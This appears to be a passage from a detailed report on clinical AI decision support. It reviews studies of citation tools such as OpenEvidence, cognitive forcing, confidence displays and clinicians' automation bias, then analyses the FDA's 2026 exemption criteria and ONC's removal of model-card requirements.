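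The last column shows that the better models had usually read the missing evidence but not quoted it. Claude Opus 5's 37.1% is therefore a poor estimate of how often its claims are wrong. Telling the models that quotations must support every point of a claim improved most of their results, so developers could reduce the problem fairly easily. The answers were also unusually easy to support, since the researchers had used a language model to generate the questions from the guidelines.

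Results were better in a test that judged whole sources. Ekenci and Altan (2026), in *Comparison of ChatGPT-Generated Patient Information on Testicular Cancer Across Two Assessment Periods*, asked ChatGPT the same 61 questions in December 2024 and August 2026. Two urologists found that 80.1% of its sources fully supported the claims in 2024 and 86.4% did in 2026, while 2.6% of the 2026 sources did not support them at all. The reputation of the sources, which a doctor can judge at a glance, improved much more than their support for the claims. The share from reputable publishers rose from 77.4% to 96.9%.

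The urologists asked ChatGPT for references only after it had answered, so it may have selected sources to fit its answer. These citations are therefore post-hoc explanations in the same sense as many heat maps. They may be useful for checking a claim, but they don't show where it came from.

### OpenEvidence and other tools in use

CORA is a research tool. The most widely used citation tool in US medicine is OpenEvidence, which answers typed questions with a summary and linked references. According to a review by a librarian and a library assistant (Martyniuk and McNeil, 2026, *OpenEvidence*), the tool is free to verified clinicians because it carries advertising, and it has licensing agreements with major journals. TechTarget's *AI-based clinical intelligence is all the rage. But who is using it?* reports that 703,265 clinicians used OpenEvidence in June 2026, averaging 39.5 queries each.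 OpenEvidence (2026) says doctors trust it because every answer is "sourced, cited, and grounded in the peer-reviewed medical literature".

OpenEvidence's sources seem to exist. Lotan, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *Reference Quality of OpenEvidence across Five Medical Specialties*, examined 4,979 citations and could not confirm that any was fabricated. They did not test whether the sources supported the answers. *OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform*, a systematic review of 11 studies, also found no fabricated citations, but found both accurate and mistaken interpretations. In the review, the tool often reinforced clinicians' decisions and less often changed them.

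UW–Madison School of Pharmacy's *UW Researchers Flag Errors in Popular AI Clinical Tool* (2026) reports that OpenEvidence made dosing errors for a heart drug, including one dangerously high dose, and answered a question about managing miscarriage by summarising research that did not apply to it. The miscarriage answer resembles the invented rosacea case, because research on the right subject can still be useless for the patient.

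In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026), 149 physicians compared pairs of answers from OpenEvidence and three leading general models without knowing which tool had produced each answer. OpenEvidence came first on all five measures, including accuracy. Its largest lead was for source quality, where the share of comparisons it won exceeded the share it lost by 38.8 percentage points.

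The survey is weak evidence about OpenEvidence's citations. In the main analysis, physicians saw only the text of the answers, with the citations removed, but still had to choose which answer had better sources and was easier to verify. Physicians who saw the citations gave broadly similar ratings. Agreement between physicians on ease of verification was barely better than chance. OpenEvidence ran the survey itself, and only 1.2% of the 12,000 physicians it emailed completed it. Feng and colleagues discuss an earlier study with the opposite result, in which 12 physicians at one institution rated general models above OpenEvidence on several measures.

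Since July 2026, OpenEvidence has also graded the papers it cites from A to D. An A means a rigorous systematic review, and a D can mean animal research, according to TechTarget's *OpenEvidence adds real-time evidence quality grading to AI*. The grades take relevance into account and could stop a doctor from acting on a study in mice. But the company describes the feature as grading the evidence, not the answers, so an A would not guarantee that the summary had interpreted the paper correctly, and it might make a misread paper more convincing.

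Evaluations of the tool also become outdated quickly. Martyniuk and McNeil asked its in-depth research mode the same question about cervical screening twice, four weeks apart, and the number of references rose from 13 to 23. Bruce (2026), in *OpenEvidence's new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark*, reports that the company released three new models in September, after most of the published evaluations.

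None of these OpenEvidence studies measured how often clinicians accept a wrong answer that comes with citations. The risk of accepting one may be greatest outside a doctor's own field, where the doctor has more trouble noticing that a relevant paper doesn't settle the question. According to TechTarget, about 70% of surgeons' OpenEvidence queries concern non-surgical topics.

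## Asking for the clinician's judgement first, and showing how reliable the system is on similar cases

The explanations tested so far relied on clinicians to check the advice, and many did not. Some designers therefore make clinicians think about a case before seeing the advice, or show them how likely the advice is to be right so that they know when to check it more carefully.

There is some reason to expect that asking for the clinician's judgement first will work. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative AI conversations, describes five experiments with 731 people in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the advice took less effort than doing the task alone. Checking a heat map against a scan may take a radiologist almost as long as reading the scan. If she has already read it, comparing her answer with the advice takes little effort.

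### Deciding before seeing the advice

Cognitive forcing is anything that interrupts a quick, habitual decision and makes a person think. Medicine used versions of it before AI, such as checklists and diagnostic time-outs. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, applied the idea to AI advice in an experiment with 199 lay people. Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement that would taste similar. A simulated AI gave suggestions with explanations and was correct for 75% of the meals.

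Some participants saw the advice immediately. Others used one of three forcing designs:

- They had to press a button to see the advice.
- They had to answer first, and could change their answer after seeing the advice.
- They had to wait 30 seconds while a message said that the AI was processing the image.

| | No AI | Advice shown immediately | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
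| Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Cognitive forcing reduced overreliance, but people given wrong advice still did much worse than people with no AI. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that having people answer first is better than having them wait.

Overall accuracy hardly changed, which suggests that forcing lowered accuracy when the AI was right. The table implies that in those cases people found the right ingredient about 72% of the time without forcing and 67% with it, a loss of about 5 points, compared with a gain of 19 points when the AI was wrong. On those figures, forcing raises average accuracy only if the AI is right less than about 79% of the time (19 / 24). The estimate is rough, but many clinical systems are more accurate than that.

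Participants found the forcing designs more complex. They also trusted them slightly less and were slightly less keen to use them, though neither difference was significant. Participants who liked or trusted their system most tended to do worse when it was wrong, so a hospital that chose an interface by satisfaction survey might choose a worse one.

Buçinca and colleagues also reported that forcing helped people get both the ingredient and its replacement right, but mainly those who enjoy effortful thinking. When the AI was wrong, though, both groups improved by a similar amount at finding the ingredient (from 8% to 29% for those who enjoy such thinking, and from 9% to 26% for the rest).

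### Clinical tests of a first judgement

The clinical results are less encouraging. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested 48 people whom they call physicians, although 18 were final-year medical students. Each classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The researchers told them that the AI had been 96% accurate in testing, but set it to be right for 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten. Half of the participants saw the AI's answer before hearing the recording, while the other half answered first and could then revise.

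Answering first made no overall difference to accuracy. On the last ten recordings, people who had answered first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who had seen the AI's answer first. With only 24 people in each group, that gap could be due to chance, but it does not support asking for the clinician's judgement first.

The participants' first answers did not get worse as the AI failed, but they lost confidence in those answers before they lost trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the 96% figure led participants to doubt themselves instead of the software. Asking for the clinician's judgement first offers little protection if the clinician gives it up as soon as the software disagrees.

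The last ten recordings were also a strange test, because the researchers paired each sound with a picture of a different sound. The mismatch should have been an extra warning that something was broken, but it may also have confused people. A system that is wrong ten times in a row is also a very different problem from one that makes an occasional mistake.

Other evidence is mixed. *AI Watchdog* mentions an experiment with 373 participants on predicting violence by psychiatric patients, in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the influence of biased advice. *Who Does What* cites work suggesting that forcing can make automation bias worse.

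In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues compared asking physicians for their answer before and after showing them an AI's analysis. The 70 US physicians, nearly all in internal medicine, worked through written cases with a customised version of GPT-4, which gave its own analysis and then summarised where that analysis matched the physician's and where it differed. Physicians who answered first scored 75% before seeing the AI's analysis and 82% after. Those who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85%, which was not significantly different from 82%, but they scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps. The researchers did not plant any wrong advice, so the trial doesn't show which order protects better against errors.

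It did find a problem specific to language models. When physicians went first, GPT-4 could read their answers before giving its own. In a sample of 58 cases, GPT-4's list included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when the physician went first, and 3% of the time when GPT-4 did. This resembles the earlier tests in which a planted hint changed a model's answer. Developers could avoid the problem by hiding the physician's answer until the model has given its own.

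Physicians who answered first also took longer, averaging 688 seconds per case compared with 631 when the AI went first, though this difference could be chance. After Everett and colleagues excluded six physicians who had not followed the instructions, the average for answering first rose to 723 seconds, and the 92-second difference became statistically significant. *Improving Clinical Imaging Systems using Cognition based Approaches* (2025) points out that independent first readings reduce the time AI could save. The extra time matters most in an emergency, which US rules on decision support treat separately.

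In the interview study *Nothing works without the doctor*, many physicians preferred to finish their own assessment first, then use the system's recommendation to question it. But a doctor who has committed to an answer may reject good advice, as may have happened in *Calibrating Reliance*.

### Showing how sure the system is

A diagnostic model usually calculates a probability for each possible diagnosis, and the interface can display these probabilities. If they are accurate, a doctor can spend less time on advice marked 98% and more on advice marked 60%.

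Rezaeian, Asan and Bayrak (2024), in *The Impact of AI Explanations on Clinicians' Trust and Diagnostic Accuracy*, studied 28 US clinicians involved in breast cancer care, about 60% of them radiologists. The clinicians classified ultrasound images as healthy, benign or malignant, first alone and then with help from a model that was 81% accurate. In four steps of ten images each, the model provided a diagnosis, then added probabilities, then the suspected tumour's location, and finally areas of high and low confidence within that location. More explanation did not always improve trust or accuracy.

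*Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan, 2025), a second analysis of the experiment, compared predictions shown with a probability of at least 90%, with a lower probability, and with none. Low confidence reduced both trust and agreement by a little under 0.2 points on a five-point scale, and clinicians spent longer on those images. A confidence display should have these effects. High confidence did not significantly increase trust, although the paper's abstract reports a substantial increase. In the 2024 melanoma study by Chanda and colleagues, by contrast, clinicians trusted high- and low-confidence predictions almost equally.

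According to the second analysis, high confidence made clinicians overrely on the model and lowered their accuracy by 1.5 percentage points (p = 0.020). But the same table lists a much larger drop of 8.7 points for low confidence, with a p-value of 0.675. For trust, agreement and time, the high- and low-confidence estimates have almost the same margin of error. For accuracy, the margins would match only if two of the numbers had been swapped. The table therefore probably contains a misprint, and the claim about overreliance should be disregarded unless the researchers confirm it.

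Even with correct figures, the experiment could not answer the question, because low-confidence images were probably harder to diagnose and every clinician saw the displays in the same order. The display that added the tumour's location also raised stress by about 0.4 points on a five-point scale, compared with the diagnosis alone.

A larger trial used a warning from outside the system. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 physicians with AI training six written cases and recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had put serious errors in three of the recommendations. One group saw only the recommendations, while the other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a numerical rating for each case, coloured red, amber or green. Each rating was the average of ratings from three language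 models from different families.

Physicians who also had the ratings scored 7.6 points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This is the best clinical evidence for any design in this section, but half of the advice was wrong. If the whole gain came from the three cases with errors, it was about 15 points on each. With only 5% of the advice wrong, the same effect would raise the average score by less than one point, and false warnings about good advice could cancel that out. Other models may also detect planted errors more easily than ChatGPT's own mistakes, some of which they might share. The trial tested the benchmark figure and the ratings together, so it cannot show which helped.

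### The system's record on similar cases

A model's confidence score can be high even when its predictions are wrong for a whole group of patients. The system can instead show how often the model was right about similar past cases, for example by adding the note "correct for 62% of similar patients" to a sepsis alert.

*Beyond Confidence Scores* (Gurney, Behzad and colleagues, 2026) recommends this design for physicians. Its evidence comes from a non-medical experiment with 272 lay people, which *Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025) describes in full. Participants used details such as age, education and job to guess whether a person earned more than $80,000 a year. The AI was right for 80% of the people whom participants judged.

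To produce the record, the researchers trained a second model, a decision tree, to predict when the first model would be wrong. The tree sorted people into groups with similar characteristics, and the screen showed how often the first model had been right about people in that person's group. The tree predicted errors with only 66% accuracy, on data the researchers had balanced between right and wrong predictions so that guessing would give 50%.

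The AI was wrong about 8 of the 40 people in the main task. The researchers chose four of these cases so that the record and the confidence score were both below 80%, which was a useful warning. In the other four, both figures were above 80% and therefore misleading. The last three columns show the odds that participants followed the AI, relative to participants who saw only its prediction.

| Display | Average score | AI right | AI wrong, useful warning | AI wrong, misleading figure |
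|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% | – | – | – |
| Prediction alone | 79.0% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Overall accuracy (80%) | 79.6% | 1.3 | 1.4 (not significant) | 1.3 (not significant) |
| Confidence in this prediction | 82.5% | 2.1 | 0.6 | 2.8 |
| Accuracy on similar people | 81.5% | 2.2 | 0.6 | 1.9 |

With both kinds of figure, participants followed the AI less when the figure was low and more when it was high, even if the high figure was misleading. Across the AI's eight errors, neither display significantly changed how often participants followed it. Most of the improvement therefore came from accepting more correct predictions.

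When the AI was wrong but confident, people who saw its record on similar cases were more likely to follow the wrong prediction than people who saw no figure. They followed it less often than people who saw a confidence score, but that difference was not significant. These results don't support Gurney and colleagues' claim that the record was especially valuable in such cases. People who saw the record also scored slightly lower on average than people who saw the confidence display, which is much easier to build.

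The idea might still work better in medicine, where a hospital could define similar patients by features that doctors recognise, such as age or kidney disease. The hospital would need enough past cases with known outcomes in each group, but groups defined narrowly enough to be informative may contain very few patients.

### Exploring a prediction

Another way to make clinicians think is to let them explore the model's predictions. In 2025, Fredriksdotter, Kuratomi Hernandez and Quintero compared two interfaces for the same sepsis prediction system (*Comparing Explanatory and Exploratory Explainable User Interfaces for AI-Supported Clinical Decision-Making*, 2026). The explanatory interface gave a fixed summary of the most important inputs, with a written interpretation. The exploratory one let users investigate the prediction interactively.

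The 17 participants included six physicians, seven nurses or paramedics and four other health professionals. Each assessed three patients with each interface, and one of the three predictions was wrong. The explanatory interface was quicker to use, took less mental effort and scored higher for usability (85.9 compared with 71.3 out of 100). Accuracy was 72.5% with the explanatory interface and 74.5% with the exploratory one, but the confidence interval for the difference ran from −15.7 to +17.6 points, so the study gives almost no evidence of which was more accurate.

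The researchers draw attention to the ten less experienced participants. Five of them resisted the wrong prediction with the explanatory interface, but only two did with the exploratory one. Of the seven participants with intensive-care experience, six (86%) resisted it with each interface. The difference between the interfaces therefore comes from three people, each of whom saw one wrong prediction per interface. That is enough to justify a larger study, but not to choose between the interfaces.

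The same caution applies to *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* (Leroy, Lee and colleagues, 2026). The software in this study underlines behaviours in a child's record that may indicate autism, lets users adjust how strict it is, and suggests a diagnosis. The 21 clinicians were right in 57% of decisions with the software and 67% without it, but the difference was not significant. Trainees were wrong every time the software was wrong, but the published percentages imply that this was only four decisions.

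### Learning a system's limits from experience

Clinicians who use a system every day might learn when to distrust it. Gaube and colleagues suggested in 2021 that hospitals could speed this up with practice cases that show a new system's strengths and weaknesses.

Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested whether physicians learn from outcomes in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*. They recruited 241 people online who said they worked as doctors. After excluding those who failed attention checks, they analysed 105 in one experiment and 118 in another. Each participant treated 60 imaginary patients with an invented disease. An AI had labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as having low sensitivity. Participants decided whether to give each patient the drug and immediately saw whether the patient recovered.

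The patients' labels were unrelated to whether they recovered. In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, the drug did nothing, and 70% recovered with or without it. The physicians then rated the drug's effectiveness from 0 to 100 for each group.

| | Labelled highly sensitive | Labelled low sensitivity | Correct rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working drug: patients treated | 89% | 56% | – |
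| Working drug: effectiveness rating | 69.5 | 51.0 | 50 |
| Useless drug: patients treated | 78% | 37% | – |
| Useless drug: effectiveness rating | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 |

The physicians continued to believe the labels, so in the first experiment they withheld a drug that worked. If they had treated the second group as often as the first, each physician would have had about five more recoveries among 30 patients. Their attitudes to AI and their ratings of its reliability did not significantly predict how often they gave the drug, just as opinions did not predict prescriptions in the sepsis experiments.

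However, each physician in the first experiment had less evidence against the labels than it seems. A typical physician treated about 27 patients in one group and 17 in the other. With so few patients, equal recovery rates are compatible with a true difference of more than 25 percentage points, so a physician who began by trusting the labels had no strong reason to stop.

The physicians' error in the second experiment is harder to excuse. A typical physician left about 19 of the 30 "low sensitivity" patients untreated and saw about 13 of them recover, the same rate as with the drug, yet the physicians rated the drug as nearly half effective for this group. They seem to have noticed recoveries after treatment without comparing them with recoveries in untreated patients.

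Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that trusting the labels may have been reasonable, since nobody knew anything about the invented disease and the instructions didn't say whether the AI had been tested. Real doctors could check a label against the patient's history and their own medical knowledge. But they would have to wait much longer for outcomes, and for many patients they would never learn them.

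The heart-sound experiment suggests that people can fail to notice when an AI system gets worse. Only 12.5% of participants mentioned the decline without prompting, and only 37.5% reported it when asked directly about changes. Schlicker and colleagues argue that hospitals and developers are better placed to detect such failures, because they can monitor a system across many patients. In the first drug experiment, for example, a hospital could have combined the records of all 105 physicians to estimate the difference in recovery between the two treated groups to within about three percentage points.

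## The US rule that exempts software whose basis a clinician can review

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many medical devices before companies can sell them. Some decision support software is exempt from this review, and one condition for the exemption is that a clinician can check the basis of the software's advice.

Congress created this exemption in the 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016. According to FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the act removed certain decision support software from the legal definition of a device.

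### The four criteria

The exemption is in section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The FDA explains how it applies the section in guidance that it issued on 6 January 2026 and replaced on 29 January. Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026) is a consultancy's transcript of the later version. The exemption covers software only if its developer intends it:

1. not to acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory testing device, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor;
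2. to display, analyse or print medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines;
3. to support or provide recommendations to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition;
4. to let that professional independently review the basis for the recommendations, so that the developer does not intend her to rely primarily on them when deciding about an individual patient.

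Software that fails any one of these criteria is a device. Only the review criterion concerns explanations. In one of the FDA's examples, a program reads a patient's record, including her latest mammogram report, and lists follow-up options for her doctor. Its developer trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites and states clearly who should use it and for which patients. The decision isn't urgent, and the program meets the other three criteria, so whether it is a device depends on the review criterion.

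The FDA still classes this program as a device because the doctor can't tell what information it took from the record, whether the cases used to build and test it resemble her own patients, or which variables most influenced the recommendation. If the developer disclosed all of this, the same program would apparently be exempt from device regulation, although its advice would be no better.

The criterion also concerns what the developer intends rather than what clinicians do. The FDA says some developers may need usability testing to find out whether their design meets the criterion, but it does not ask them to show that doctors read the disclosures or that those who do reject wrong advice.

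Developers have to interpret the criteria themselves, and the law firm DLA Piper (2026) warns that a mistake can have serious commercial and legal consequences. The health secretary can also bring exempt software back under regulation, after a comment period, if the software is reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences.

### What the FDA asks developers to disclose

The guidance is not binding, and developers can meet the criterion on review in other ways. The FDA recommends that they provide:

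- the software's purpose, its intended users and the patients it is for;
- the information it needs about a patient, with instructions on how to obtain it, why it is relevant and how good it must be;
- a plain-language account of how the developer built and validated the algorithm, covering the general approach, the data and the results of clinical studies;
- relevant information about the individual patient with each output, including anything missing or unexpected in the data.

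Most of this describes the software in general and can go in its labelling; only the last item concerns the individual patient. The FDA adds that doctors will understand a recommendation better if they can see how the software applied its logic to that patient, for example by matching the patient's details to the criteria in a guideline.

Software that follows a written rule can easily show the basis for its advice, because the patient's match to the rule is the actual reason for it. The developer of an opaque model would probably have to use a post-hoc method, such as SHAP, to list the key variables. The FDA doesn't recommend any test of whether such a list reflects how the model produced its output, so a plausible but misleading list might satisfy the criterion.

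The agency also advises developers to avoid information overload by putting the most useful information first and making further detail available. This is sensible because clinicians in the earlier studies often skipped long explanations.

### Automation bias and urgent decisions

The FDA considers how automated the software is and how urgent the decision is when judging whether a clinician can really review the basis of its advice. The agency thinks urgency worsens automation bias, so software for urgent decisions fails the review criterion, however good its explanations are. An alert for sepsis or stroke is a device for this reason and because it gives a specific diagnosis.

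Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the FDA left the meaning of "urgent" open in 2022 and still has not defined it precisely. The FDA's examples offer some help. Software that estimates a patient's risk of dying within 90 days or a year of a lung transplant can avoid device requirements. Software that predicts death during the operation or hospital stay from near real-time measurements can't, because staff would use it to decide whether to escalate care immediately. But the FDA also treats a prediction that a heart failure patient will need hospital care as urgent, without giving a time limit. A developer whose software predicts problems over the next two weeks would have to guess whether the FDA would consider that urgent.

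### How the 2026 guidance differs from the 2022 version

Law firms disagree about how much the FDA changed in January 2026. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) calls the updates incremental, while DLA Piper sees a "notable departure" from the earlier guidance. McDermott Will & Schulte's *FDA loosens the reins* (2026) describes a more hands-off approach that will let companies sell more products without FDA review.

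Comparing the 2026 text with the September 2022 version, which a consultancy has transcribed as Innolitics' *2017 FDA Guidance* (2022), shows that each firm has a point:

| Subject | September 2022 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Advice for urgent decisions | Fails the criteria on recommendations and on review | Fails the criterion on review |
| A single specific recommendation | Fails the criterion on recommendations | Still fails, but the FDA will not enforce device requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria |
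| A risk score for a disease | Counts as a specific output, so the software is a device | The sentence on risk scores is gone, and the FDA will not enforce device requirements for some long-term scores |
| Automation bias | Discussed mainly under recommendations, with a warning that people accept a single answer more readily than a list | Discussed under review, without that warning |
| Description of the algorithm | A summary of its logic or methods | A summary of the general approach, which could include its logic or methods |

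The treatment of software for urgent decisions hardly changed. Under the 2022 guidance, such software failed both the criterion on recommendations and the criterion on review, and the FDA later removed the first ground. Covington reports that the FDA moved the limit from the first criterion to the second, but the second already included it. As an article in the National Law Review pointed out, the version of 6 January still applied the old ground in at least one place. The version of 29 January deleted the leftover wording, which is the only revision it lists.

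The change for single recommendations is much larger. In 2022, the FDA listed software that used a patient's diagnosis and biopsy results to identify one specific chemotherapy drug as an example of a device. In 2026, it dropped that example and listed as exempt a program that tells a doctor when a patient belongs to the group for which the agency has approved a particular drug. It also removed software that identified patients with possible opioid addiction from its examples of devices.

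Some of this reverses restrictions added in 2022. According to Akin Gump's *FDA Changes Direction in Final CDS Guidance*, that year's version significantly narrowed the exemption compared with the 2019 draft.

When the FDA has only promised not to enforce its requirements, the software is still legally a device. The agency could change that policy without a new law, so a developer relying on it is less protected than one whose software meets all four criteria.

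The FDA gave no new evidence for dropping its warning about single answers, but the evidence for the warning was never strong. In Spitzer's radiology experiment, the list of diagnoses helped radiologists least. The list also contained worse advice, so the result doesn't prove that lists are more dangerous than single answers, but it gives no reason to think they are safer.

The 2026 changes make the criterion on clinician review more important, because more software that gives a single answer can now reach clinicians without FDA review if they can check its basis. But the agency now asks for slightly less detail about how the algorithm works.

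### A heart-risk score over years and over a day

One of the FDA's examples is software that estimates a patient's risk of cardiovascular events, such as heart attacks. It uses the patient's weight, smoking history, blood pressure and level of BNP, a substance in the blood that rises when the heart is under strain. Suppose it shows a doctor an estimated risk of 18% over the next ten years.

The 2022 guidance classified this software as a device because it counted a risk score as a specific output. Under the 2026 guidance, the FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements as long as the doctor can review the basis of the score. The developer would need to show the four inputs, describe the patients whose data produced the formula, report how well the formula predicted events in other patients, and flag a missing BNP result. A doctor with this information could notice that the record wrongly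 lists the patient as a current smoker, correct the error and recalculate the risk. She has time to do this because a decision about long-term prevention can usually wait until the next appointment.

If the developer added genetic variants with no established relevance to heart risk, the FDA would treat the software as a device again. The doctor could see that a variant had raised the score but would have no accepted medical knowledge for judging whether it should have.

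If the software instead uses the same four inputs to predict the patient's risk over the next 24 hours, the FDA says that it is a device and remains a focus of its oversight. The FDA doesn't give a reason in the example, but the obvious one is that the decision is urgent. A doctor who sees a high risk for tonight has to decide quickly whether to admit the patient, and may have no chance to read about the validation study.

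The two versions could have identical screens, with equally clear and faithful explanations. The FDA treats them differently because of how much time the doctor has to use the explanation.

### A language-model assistant that cites guidelines

Classifying a language-model assistant is harder because the FDA's guidance has no example of one. The guidance mentions AI only as one of the methods a developer might have to describe, and Covington lists AI among the subjects the agency did not address. The following classification is therefore an interpretation.

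Suppose a doctor enters the diagnosis and laboratory results of a patient with end-stage kidney disease and asks a software assistant about treatment. The assistant searches clinical guidelines, lists several options and links to the passages it used. Typed notes and single laboratory results are medical information, so the assistant meets the first two criteria, unless it also lets doctors upload a photograph or a heart tracing for analysis. A list of options meets the criterion on recommendations if the assistant is for professionals, because software that advises patients is a device.

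Links to guidelines would probably not be enough to meet the criterion on review. The FDA's example of an exempt program for the same disease identifies the guidelines, shows how the patient's details match their criteria for each treatment, and indicates whether any expected information was missing. By contrast, the FDA classes as a device a program that ranks depression treatments using clinical studies without giving doctors the full study reports or identifying the studies that best match the patient.

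The assistant would therefore have to explain why each passage applies to this patient. This could help in the hypothetical rosacea case, where an accurate passage about the right disease did not cover the patient, who was pregnant. But a language model would presumably write that explanation, and it might also overlook the pregnancy.

The developer would also have to describe the data used to build the software and the studies that validated it. A company that builds its assistant on another company's general-purpose model may not know what text that model was trained on. Validation is also difficult, because good results on kidney disease are weak evidence of how well the assistant handles a rash.

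Open-ended questions also make it harder to qualify for the exemption, because a doctor might ask the same assistant about long-term blood pressure treatment and about the dose of a drug for a collapsing patient. The criteria depend on the intended use, so a developer could state that the assistant is not for emergencies, but some doctors would probably use it in emergencies anyway. An assistant limited to non-urgent questions in one specialty, with a clear match between each source and the patient, could plausibly qualify, and would have a much stronger case than one that answers any question.

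The FDA has started to consider such questions for software that is already a device. In August, FDA (2026) announced a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, meaning models that produce new text or images. According to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback On Regulatory Approach For Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the paper assesses risk by how independently the software acts and how much harm could follow if someone relies on a wrong output. A heart-risk score that leaves the decision to the user is less independent than an instruction to seek emergency care. The agency also says a chatbot might become more directive during a conversation, which would make it hard to classify in advance.

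The paper received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*, but it does not change any requirements. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the FDA plans to follow it with formal guidance.

### Images, and the evidence for the rule

Software that analyses a medical image fails the first criterion, so no explanation can exempt it. The FDA counts X-rays, CT scans and photographs of skin as medical images, along with any ordinary photograph that the software analyses for a medical purpose. The agency's examples of devices include software that highlights abnormalities in an image and software that lists possible diagnoses based on an abnormality's appearance.

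Software that recommends the same diagnosis can be regulated differently depending on whether a radiologist or the software interprets the image. The FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements for software that turns a radiologist's written findings into a summary with a recommended diagnosis, but software that analyzes the scan to find the abnormality is a device.

Many of the experiments in earlier sections used mammograms, chest X-rays, brain scans or skin photographs, and the FDA regulates software that analyzes such images whether or not it explains its output. The sepsis experiments did not depend on images, but advice about the next hour's dose would almost certainly count as urgent. There is therefore least evidence about the software whose regulation depends on whether a clinician can review its basis. The closest studies are those of prescribing alerts, written cases and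 CORA's answers from guidelines.

The exemption assumes that clinicians who can review the basis of advice will not rely primarily on the advice. Later experiments give this assumption little support. The FDA's only citation on automation bias, in both 2022 and 2026, is a 2004 paper from an aerospace conference. The research on prescribing alerts is the most relevant, since the FDA lists warnings about drug interactions as exempt. In that research, as in the CORA study and Jabbour's heat-map experiment, some participants followed wrong advice despite having information in front of them that could have exposed the error. None of these experiments tested the full set of disclosures that the FDA recommends, so those disclosures may work better.

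### Labels for predictive tools in health records

A separate set of federal rules has required developers to disclose how they built predictive tools, whether or not the tools were devices. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) certifies electronic health record software. Developers have a commercial reason to seek certification, because providers need certified software to take part in a Medicare programme that affects their payments. In 2024, 99% of hospitals reported having certified software, according to Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026).

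A rule known as HTI-1 added requirements for decision support. According to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024), developers had until 31 December 2024 to provide plain-language facts about each tool, called source attributes. Users could see them on the screen or through a link. ONC's *Decision support interventions* (2025) lists the attributes, which for a predictive tool begin with who developed it, who paid for it and what its output means. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a critical blog post, counts 31 for predictive tools, including the training data, known risks, validation results and monitoring plans. Developers also had to manage the tools' risks.

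People often call the resulting label a model card. It describes a tool in general and doesn't explain the tool's advice for a particular patient, but its contents overlap heavily with what the FDA recommends for exempt software.

ONC's proposed rule HTI-5, which the Federal Register (2025) published on 29 December 2025, would have abolished the model cards. It would have removed 34 of the 60 certification criteria and revised seven, including the one on decision support. Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability* reports that ONC's reasons included a lack of demonstrated clinical usefulness. ONC received more than 6,400 comments. In one, the American Hospital Association asked ONC to keep the decision support criterion as it was, according to TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule* (2026).

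The final rule of October 2026 removes 14 criteria instead of the proposed 34, but it still abolishes the model cards, as proposed. Developers will no longer have to provide source attributes for any decision support tool or follow the risk management requirements for predictive ones. The HTI-1 requirements remain in force until the change takes effect on 28 December 2026. According to Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026), a further proposal, HTI-6, could appear before the end of the year.

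Nonalgorithmic reports that ONC gave three reasons for removing the cards: clinicians rarely opened them during care, the cost of compliance discouraged investment, and the safety of algorithms was a matter for the FDA and for federal rules against discrimination. The first reason fits badly with the FDA's exemption, which lets software avoid device regulation partly because clinicians can read very similar information. The two positions don't strictly contradict each other, since the FDA also wants information about the individual patient to accompany each output. But if clinicians rarely open a general description of a tool, they may also leave much of what the FDA recommends unread.

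The cards may still have been useful even though clinicians made little use of them. Nonalgorithmic and some commenters on the proposal argue that the cards' main readers were the hospital staff who choose and oversee software. A hospital committee can compare a vendor's reported accuracy with the results of thousands of the hospital's own alerts, which a clinician treating one patient cannot do.

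Hospitals can still require the same information in their contracts, though a small hospital may have little power to insist on it. National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* (2026) advises developers of predictive tools to check which obligations they still have under those contracts, FDA requirements and nondiscrimination law.

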